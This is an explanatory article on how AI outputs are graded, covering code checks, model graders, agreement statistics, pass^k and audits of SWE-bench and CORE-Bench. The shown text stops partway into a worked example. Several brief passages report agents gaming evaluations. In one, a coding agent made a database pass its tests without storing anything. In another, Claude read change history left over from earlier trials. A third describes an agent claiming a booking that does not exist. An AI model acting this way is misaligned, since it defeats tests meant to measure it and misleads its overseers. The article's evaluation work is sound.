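# Grading AI Outputs: Code Checks, Source Comparison, Model Graders and Human Review, and How to Keep Them Consistent

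## Graders, their errors and their consistency

Grading turns an AI system's outputs into scores during testing. Developers grade outputs to decide whether a new version is fit for release, and researchers grade them to compare models on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks. There are usually far more outputs than people could read, so programs or other language models assign most scores, and they make mistakes too. A reported success rate therefore depends on both the system and its grader.

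An online shop might use an AI agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue payments, to answer refund requests. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent should find the order, refund $40 and tell the customer when the money will arrive. The shop runs the agent on this request 100 times and wants to know how often it gets everything right.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the terms needed here. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, in this case the kettle request and the shop's records. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. The *output* is what the agent produces in a trial, here the message to the customer and the changed order database. The *transcript* is the complete record of the trial, including tool calls and reasoning. The transcript may not match the final state, since an agent may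 write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A *grader* is whatever assigns a score or a pass/fail verdict to the output, and one task can have several.

A *code check* is an ordinary program that applies a fixed rule. For the kettle, it could query the database for a refund of exactly $40. The simplest example in OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service the company is phasing out, is a string check, which returns 1 if the output matches a given text and 0 otherwise. Code checks are fast and cheap, but they can fail a correct answer that takes an unexpected form.

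*Source comparison* checks whether a document or data record supports the claims in an output. If the agent promises the money within five days, the grader looks for that promise in the shop's refund policy. A similar method compares the output with a *reference answer*, which someone has already accepted as correct. A program, a language model or a person can do the comparing.

A *model grader* is a language model instructed to score outputs, usually against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria. It is also called an LLM-as-judge, judge or autograder. It can assess whether the reply to the customer was clear and considerate, which is hard to express as a fixed rule. It costs more than a code check, and its verdict on the same output can change from one run to the next.

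In *human review*, people apply the rubric or their own expertise. Anthropic describes human graders as the gold standard and the means of calibrating model graders, but also as slow and expensive. People also disagree with one another, so human labels contain some error.

### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Three properties of a grader are easy to confuse. *Repeatability* is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it regrades an output under the same conditions. *Agreement between graders* is how often different graders give the same verdict on the same output. *Validity* is how well the verdicts track the quality the test is meant to measure.

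A program that always returns "pass" is perfectly repeatable, and two copies of it always agree, but it is worthless as a grader. The sample Python grader in OpenAI's documentation is such a program. Its single working line returns the top score of 1.0 for any output, as a placeholder for the developer's own rule. A team that forgot to replace it would see top scores on every run.

Model graders show a milder form of the same fault. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had model graders repeatedly choose the better of two answers, presented in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, reached a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But it was also consistently biased by position, with about 69% of its choices falling on the same position, whereas a grader judging only content would split evenly.

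In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model graders each scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For nine of the graders, one score per essay was enough to reach the study's threshold for self-consistency, and the other three needed two. However, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points on the same essays, and averaging more scores from one grader does not correct that kind of difference.

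A correlation with human scores would not have revealed it either. All 12 graders had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation stays the same when a grader takes 100 points off every essay. A constant offset is harmless if the scores are only used to rank the essays, but with a pass mark of 600 it can change who fails.

High agreement between graders is weak evidence that their grades are valid, because graders can share a mistake. Three models that all reward confident prose will all overrate a confident wrong answer. Checking validity requires comparing the grades with an outside reference, normally a set of outputs with trusted labels.

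An internal-consistency coefficient, a statistic from educational testing, can be calculated without labelled answers, but it mostly reflects the answers being graded rather than the grader's accuracy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point checklists. The coefficient was 0.5223 on the model's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free labels for the same answers, so a perfect grader would have scored almost the same. In a simulation, Zhu held the grader's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68.

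The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, also tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

### The errors in a confusion table

Suppose experts examined all 100 refund outputs and found 60 correct and 40 wrong. The shop's grader passes 95% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. A *confusion table* compares the grader's verdicts with the experts' labels. A *false pass* is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a *false fail* is a correct output that it rejects.

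| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 57 | 3 (false fails) | 60 |
| Wrong output | 4 (false passes) | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The grader's verdicts give a success rate of 61%, close to the true rate of 60%, even though seven of them are wrong, because the four false passes and three false fails almost cancel. That is fine if the shop only wants the overall rate. But if it uses the verdicts to decide which outputs to let through, about 7% of those it lets through (4 of 61) are wrong.

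How far the errors cancel also depends on how good the agent is. If only 20 of the 100 outputs were correct, the same grader would pass 19 of those and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, for a score of 27%. If 90 were correct, the score would be 86.5% on average. The errors balance exactly when two thirds of the outputs are correct. Below that point the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. An agent that improved from 20% to 90% would therefore appear to have gained 59.5 points instead of 70. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the score for them, as described in the section on human review.

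Real graders can err mostly in one direction. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall error rate of 4.72%, but it accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore favoured the answer, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

### Agreement beyond chance

The grader and the experts agree on 57 + 36 = 93 of the 100 outputs, a *raw agreement* of 0.93. This number is hard to interpret alone because the program that always returns "pass" would score 0.60 on the same outputs, and 0.98 on a batch where 98 of 100 were correct.

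*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader passes 61% of outputs and the experts pass 60%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass the same output with probability 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.366 and both would fail it with probability 0.39 × 0.40 = 0.156, so chance agreement is 0.522. Observed agreement is 0.93, which gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.522) / (1 − 0.522), or about 0.85. The grader therefore achieves about 85% of the possible agreement beyond chance. For the always-pass program, observed and chance agreement are both 0.60, so kappa is 0.

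Correcting for chance agreement makes kappa sensitive to the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. If the same grader marks a set in which 98 of 100 outputs are correct, raw agreement rises to 0.95, chance agreement rises to 0.92, and kappa falls to 0.40. In an extreme case from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked whether 100 edited texts contained the intended change. One answered yes every time and the other 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the texts, but kappa was 0.00. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low kappa makes sense because a sample with almost no negative cases cannot show whether the raters would recognise one. The two error rates do not depend on the mix in this way, provided that the outputs stay equally hard to grade, so reports of kappa should include them.

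Norman and colleagues want kappa to replace raw agreement as the main measure reported. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 human comparisons of paired answers, their 21 model graders matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But at that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, so chance agreement can't explain the whole gap. Their raw figure also excludes comparisons that people had called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

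*Krippendorff's alpha* rests on the same idea but measures disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha works for any number of raters, allows missing verdicts and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. The last feature matters when graders give marks, because kappa in its basic form counts 2 against 9 on a ten-point scale as no worse than 7 against 8. In one of the paper's examples, four observers rate 12 items, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are treated as category labels and 0.85 if they are treated as equally spaced numbers, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring values. With two raters and pass/fail verdicts, alpha is nearly equal to kappa, and for the refund table it is also 0.85.

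Alpha measures repeatability when the verdicts come from repeated runs of one model grader, and agreement when they come from different graders. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses it the first way, treating each run as a separate rater. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three model graders from different companies scored the same 200 samples, and alpha was as low as 0.42 on one of the quality measures. By convention, 0.67 is the lowest acceptable value. Alpha for factual correctness was 0.68 on question answering but 0.55 on summaries, so a figure from one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

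### Why repeated scores vary

When the shop grades 100 trials of one task, the scores will differ for two reasons. The outputs differ, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may take a different route to the refund each time. The grader may also give different verdicts on identical outputs. With only one verdict per output, the shop can't tell these two sources of variation apart. To separate them, it has to save some outputs and grade each one several times. Any variation among the verdicts on a single output comes from the grader, and a working code check should show none.

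Sunkavalli's essays were frozen in this sense and scored repeatedly, so the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) could be split by source. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of it. Constant differences in strictness between graders accounted for 16.7%, and graders' disagreements about particular essays for another 14.3%. Inconsistency when the same grader rescored the same essay accounted for 7.8%. In this experiment, the choice of grader affected scores considerably more than a grader's inconsistency with itself.

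Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, include fresh outputs in the calculation as well. They treat a score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the task, an effect of the particular output, a fixed offset for the grader and a remainder, which contains the wavering. Suppose the benchmark has *n* tasks with *m* outputs each, and one grader drawn from a panel scores everything. The variance of the final average is then

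task variance / *n* + output variance / (*n* × *m*) + remainder / (*n* × *m*) + grader variance.

The last term is not divided by anything. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, with one output per question, the four terms are about 0.019, 0.003, 0.019 and 0.947. With ten outputs per question, the total falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. A strict grader is strict about every output, so collecting more outputs does not help, but using several graders does. The offsets are measured from the average of a five-model panel, so a bias common to all five would not show up in them.

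### Success in k trials

An average success rate does not tell the shop whether a customer can count on the agent. Two further measures describe what happens over several trials of the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

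pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

With *p* = 0.75 and three trials, pass@3 is about 0.98 and pass^3 is 0.75 cubed, about 0.42. Code-generation researchers adopted pass@k because a programmer can test several proposals and keep one that works, but the customer with the broken kettle can't choose among several attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for agents in roles like customer service, where people expect the same good result every time.

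In practice *p* is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from *n* trials with *s* successes. The standard method considers every possible group of *k* trials among the *n*. It estimates pass^k as the share of groups in which every trial succeeded, and pass@k as the share with at least one success. With 6 successes in 8 trials, there are 56 groups of three, of which 20 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.36. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.75 gives 0.42. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut is too high on average, while the standard method is right on average. Both methods assume that one trial does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states this condition explicitly. The condition fails if, for example, the refund from the first trial is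 still in the database, because the second trial is then a different task.

For a benchmark with many tasks, pass^k must be calculated for each task before averaging. If an agent always solves one task and solves another half the time, its average pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or 0.56. Cubing its mean success rate of 0.75 instead gives 0.42. Results from eight runs of each model on *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) show how large the error from this shortcut can be.

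| Model | pass^1 | pass^1 cubed | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average success rate, but GLM-5.2 passed about a sixth of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed almost none that consistently. A user could therefore give GLM-5.2 a known set of tasks with some confidence, which they couldn't tell from the average alone.

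The spread is just as wide in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 trials each. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by pass^20. These pass^20 figures are somewhat high because they use the shortcut. A task with 19 successes in 20 trials counts as 0.36, even though the agent failed it once.

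More trials per task do not replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and found an average success rate of 0.48. As an estimate for tasks of that kind in general, this average had a standard error (the usual measure of how far an average may be off) of 0.073. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

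The grader's errors also build up over repeated trials. Suppose the refund agent is always right and the grader fails 5% of correct outputs at random. The measured pass^10 is then 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the false fails instead fell on the same 5% of tasks every time, pass^10 would be 0.95. These two graders have the same error rate, and only grading the same outputs again would tell them apart. Likewise, an agent that is always wrong gets a pass@10 of about 0.65 if the grader passes 10% of wrong outputs at random.

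## Code checks

A code check replaces a requirement with a condition that a program can test. The refund shop requires that the customer get back the $40 paid for the kettle. To check this, a programmer has to decide where to look, what form the evidence should take and how much variation to allow. The resulting condition may be stricter or looser than the requirement.

### The main kinds

*Exact matching* is the string check mentioned earlier. If the expected text is "40.00", an agent that answers "$40" fails. *Pattern matching* accepts any text of a given shape, which programmers usually describe in a notation called a regular expression. The pattern `\$40(\.00)?` matches both "$40" and "$40.00". It misses "40 dollars", and it also matches part of "$400" and of "We cannot refund your $40".

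A *numeric tolerance* lets an answer differ slightly from the expected value. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, such as one cent, while a relative tolerance is a share of the expected value. A relative tolerance of 0.01% allows an error of less than half a cent on a $40 refund but up to $1 on a $10,000 refund. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a checker for mathematical answers with this 0.01% tolerance, using answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all of them when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more.

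A *symbolic equivalence check* is for mathematical answers that can be written in many correct forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. The program extracts the final answer from the response, standardizes its notation and parses it into an expression. A computer algebra system then tests whether this expression minus the reference answer simplifies to zero. Any of these steps can fail, for example if the parser can't read an unusual notation.

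*Unit tests* run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Grading a change to existing software takes two sets of them. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must pass after the change, which is evidence that the change fixed the bug. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, which is evidence that nothing else broke. For example, if the shop's refund function crashes on orders with a discount code, a fail-to-pass test would request a refund for a discounted kettle, and a pass-to-pass test would check that the refund for a full-price kettle is still $40.

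SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects, uses both sets to grade each *patch*, or code change. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains that its tests, which the agent never sees, come from the change the project's own developers made to solve the problem.

A *final-state check*, such as the database query for the kettle refund, inspects the environment after the trial and ignores the agent's message. Anthropic describes two benchmarks that work this way. WebArena, which tests web-browsing agents, checks that an order exists in the shop's records, not just that a confirmation page appeared. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, inspects files, settings and databases. A final-state check should also look for unwanted changes, because a query for one $40 refund will pass an agent that also refunded the customer's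 other orders.

A *format check* tests only the structure of an output, for example whether it is valid JSON (a common data format) with an order number and an amount. It doesn't test whether the amount is right, but a format problem can stop a later check from finding a correct answer. Mathematics models often use a typesetting command to put their final answer in a box. The four checker configurations in Xin's study accepted between 0% and 75.1% of boxed answers, partly because some of them were never described as supporting boxes.

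### What determinism guarantees

Code checks are considered reliable because the same output always gets the same verdict, anyone can read the rule, and there is no learned model for the system to fool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this argument for training, where the check's verdict is the reward. The only failure it considers is passing a wrong output, but checkers for mathematical answers more often make the opposite error of rejecting a correct one.

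The argument works well when the coded condition is the requirement itself. A counterexample to the claim that all odd numbers above 1 are prime must be odd, greater than 1 and not prime, and a program can test all three conditions. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used checks of this kind for theorems in algebra and number theory. One of its authors independently judged 177 model outputs and found no errors caused by a checker. With a sample of that size, the checkers' error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, at 95% confidence.

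A code check is repeatable because it is deterministic, but its validity depends on how well its condition matches the requirement, and most requirements are hard to express in code. Anthropic reports an error in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Several tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it (> instead of ≥). An agent that followed the instructions and stopped at the target would fail on every run.

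*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes the opposite error. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests without storing anything. The agent had noticed that the test data followed a predictable pattern, so it had the database calculate the expected answers instead.

Even a formal proof checker has this limit. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that the proof checker Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind.

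Repeatability depends on the environment. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a lack of memory can make several trials fail together. Leftovers can also help an agent, as in some internal tests where Claude gained an advantage by reading the change history from earlier trials. Running the tests several times on one saved patch, each time in a fresh environment, shows whether the verdict is stable.

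### Correct answers that fail

Xin's main experiment measured false fails without human judgement. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, so any rejected rewrite is certain to be a false fail. Xin scored each of the four configurations only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

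| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| String, numeric and symbolic checks in sequence | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same software library under two settings, which gave different results on 49.9% of the answers. Under the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so difficult mathematics played little part. For example, the checker could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

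The checker in the second row never rejected a rewrite it could read, but it gave no verdict on about one in eight. An evaluator who counts those cases as wrong answers blames the model for a fault in the checker. The same checker accepted off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards, so a perfect record on correct answers doesn't show how a checker treats wrong ones.

These percentages are not error rates on real outputs, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used real outputs from a small reasoning model, which answered about 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Xu and colleagues kept the 226,000 correctly formatted answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected. Two other language models reassessed them, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it.

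By that standard, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, which differs from the share of correct answers that were rejected. In the refund example, 3 of the 39 rejected outputs (7.7%) were correct, although the grader rejected only 5% of correct outputs. For rule-based checkers in mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, so the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. When they accept a mathematics answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, so a model's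 true score in mathematics is usually somewhat higher than its measured score. Xu and colleagues recover some of the wrongly rejected answers by having a small language model review the rejections, as the section on combining graders explains.

### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest version. Its score rose to 95% soon afterwards, after changes to the tasks, the grading and the software around the model.

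*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates the effects of these changes. The benchmark's developers first replaced the scaffold, the software through which the model runs commands and uses tools, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which raised the score from 42% to 78%. Repairs to the tasks and their grading then raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the gain came from the scaffold, and most of the rest came from correcting the false fails.

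Some of the false fails came from a numeric tolerance. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. If the three runs gave 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the range would be about 95.7 to 96.7. But some code gives the same result on every run, which shrinks the range to a single value. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered 96.12 and failed because the check required 96.124991….

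Other tasks had more than one valid reading. In all, the developers regraded eight tasks by hand and marked them correct. They removed a ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer at its web address.

These errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. As agents improve, genuine failures become rarer and the grader's mistakes account for a larger share of the recorded failures. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a manually validated score only for the Opus 4.5 entry. The next entry's 62.22% comes from the automatic grader, so part of the gap between them may come from the difference in grading.

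### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions, and published the remaining 500 in August 2024. In February 2026 it reported a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-examined every flaw they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws in their tests or descriptions.

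The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it covered, but that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed and an unfair test is one reason for failing. Those 82 tasks are 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code, since o3 would tend to pass those tasks, which would keep them out of the sample.

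OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it then audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. AI agents with access to the code examined each of these several times, and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own views before they saw the automatic analysis, and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither count covers the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

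OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that the recommendation had lasted five months. OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit, so others can't easily check the findings.

### Four kinds of flaw

OpenAI sorted most of the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro into four types. *Overly strict tests* enforce a detail that the task description leaves open. One example is pylint-4551, a task from SWE-bench Verified. Pylint analyses Python code, and the task is to make its diagrams show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The original developers' tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. If an agent draws the diagrams correctly with a differently named function, the test file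 stops with an import error before it tests any diagrams.

An *underspecified prompt* omits a larger requirement that the tests check. For example, the description of sympy-18199, also from SWE-bench Verified, covers one bug in an algebra library, but the developers' change fixed three, and the tests check all three.

*Low-coverage tests* check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. One SWE-Bench Pro task requires letting forum users register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. This example comes from *swe bench pro is even worse*, an independent, Claude-assisted review of 100 random tasks.

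A *misleading prompt* points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. The same review found a task about an "is not one of" operator, which should return true when a value is missing from a list. The tests expect false, so an agent that follows the description fails.

Low coverage is the only one of the four issues that mainly produces false passes. The engineers and the AI agents also differed most on it. The engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

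A model can still pass an unfair test if it saw the original solution in training, so on such tasks the benchmark partly measures memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, yet the model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate software version that introduced it.

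Aggarwal and Hu checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for overly strict tests. They used two language models to compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task only if both models judged its tests too strict. They flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged task, django-16667, is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. Its test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which the description never mentions.

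To test the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. This time, 61% passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because looser tests also accept more bad code. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

Unfair tests don't necessarily change how agents rank. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) studied a benchmark in which some tests depend on a name or file path the agent cannot know. Agents failed the affected tasks in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar tasks without the problem, but their ranking held up when Ding removed the affected tests.

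### Wrong code that passes

A unit test covers only the inputs that its author chose. Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to confirm their own fixes, not to catch every incorrect one. In django-10973, the code has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The test uses a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would break on a numeric one. Tests may also miss damage elsewhere in the program. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4% of the patches it found certainly incorrect were wrong because they made faulty changes in addition to the fix.

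The password example comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote plausible but wrong patches, then wrote tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had found inadequate tests in only 26 tasks, so the estimate of how many tasks have inadequate tests depends heavily on how hard researchers look.

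Stronger tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of short programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of the programs were incorrect.

The survey concludes that checkers for mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct outputs, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified's tests make both kinds of error, which partly cancel in the total scores. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise the scores of the 30 leading submissions by up to 9 percentage points at the median, and Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the scores of the leading 30 by 14.56 points on average. As with the refund grader, the cancellation makes the overall score more accurate but doesn't help anyone decide which patches to install. Project maintainers also reject some correct patches for other reasons, which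 the section on human review describes.

### Testing the check

Anthropic advises developers to write a reference solution for each task and confirm that it passes. This proves that the task is solvable, but not that the check is fair to other solutions. Every SWE-bench task already has a reference solution, which is the developers' own fix, and the fix for pylint-4551 passes that task's tests.

A better test of a check includes correct outputs in unexpected forms and wrong outputs that look right. For the kettle refund, the database check should pass a refund stored as 40 or 40.00, and fail a refund of $400, a refund on the wrong order, and two refunds of $40. Xin's rewrites apply the same idea to mathematical answers on a large scale.

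If an advanced model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than hard. Reading those failed outputs uncovers correct answers that the check rejected, as it did in CORE-Bench, but someone must also read the passing outputs to find wrong answers that the check accepted.

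## Comparison with a source or a reference answer

No code check can anticipate every way an agent might tell a customer that a refund is coming. A grader that compares meanings doesn't need to anticipate the wording, but its verdict can depend on whether it compares the output with a reference answer or with a source. For example, two accurate summaries of a news article may share few facts because their writers chose different ones, so a summary can differ from the reference even though the article supports every sentence in it.

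### When a reference answer helps

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the difference by giving a model grader the source, a reference answer, both or neither, and having it look for errors in two kinds of output. The table shows the grader's *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it did not flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

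| What the grader saw besides the output | Questions with one right answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Source | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Reference answer | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.62 |

For questions with one right answer, the reference was more useful than the source, although part of this advantage is trivial because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. For news summaries, the reference was useless on its own, and adding it to the article made grading worse. The grader flagged 70% of correct sentences when it had both, up from 31% with the article alone, probably because it treated facts missing from the reference as errors.

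Reference answers need vetting. FACTS Search, a Google benchmark of questions that require a web search, includes only questions for which three people each confirmed that the answer was correct, was the only acceptable one, and was unlikely to change within five years (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*).

Model graders sometimes ignore the reference and rely on what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and writing candidate answers to match each version. A grader that follows its instructions should accept the candidate that matches the reference it is given. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a grader would get by rejecting everything. GPT-5's accuracy fell only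 from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the swapped reference was a wrong answer the grader had given, so the likely cause was what the graders had learned in training. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem, which matters most when the right answer has changed since the grader was trained.

The same fault can occur with correct references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand and found one error, in which the model ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different reading of the question. With only 30 verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as about 17%.

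### Checking an output claim by claim

Source comparison usually has four steps. A language model splits the output into individual claims, a search finds passages relevant to each claim, a grader decides whether the passages support it, and a formula combines the verdicts.

*Splitting* is hard because each claim has to make sense alone. "It arrives by Friday" can't be checked until someone replaces "it" with "the $40 refund". *DecMetrics* (2025) includes this rewriting step and also identifies statements that no source could verify, such as hypotheticals, because counting them as unsupported would penalise the output unfairly. However, the model may correct an error while rewriting a claim. HallDetect, from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar's *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), avoids this by copying claims word for word.

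*Finding the passage* matters because long sources cost more to process and can make the relevant sentence harder to find. HallDetect divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and compares each claim with every resulting passage, at most 31 in total. Kumar and colleagues gave their grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. With only those sentences, the grader found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms.

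*Deciding* means judging whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not contain the information. *Combining* can mean reporting the share of supported claims, or failing the whole output if any claim lacks support.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that checking single claims generally detects errors in long answers better than checking whole sentences. Their methods used no source and relied on how consistently a model repeated each point when it answered the same question again. But splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the most common errors were claims that added outside knowledge or drew an invalid inference.

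A bigger difficulty is that there is no single correct number of claims. In that study, one splitting method extracted 12,533 claims and another extracted 29,036 from what appears to be the same text. The number of claims is the denominator of the score, so scores from different splitters aren't comparable. An output with one wrong claim scores 0.80 if the splitter finds five claims and 0.90 if it finds ten.

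### A worked example

Suppose the shop's refund policy has four sentences:

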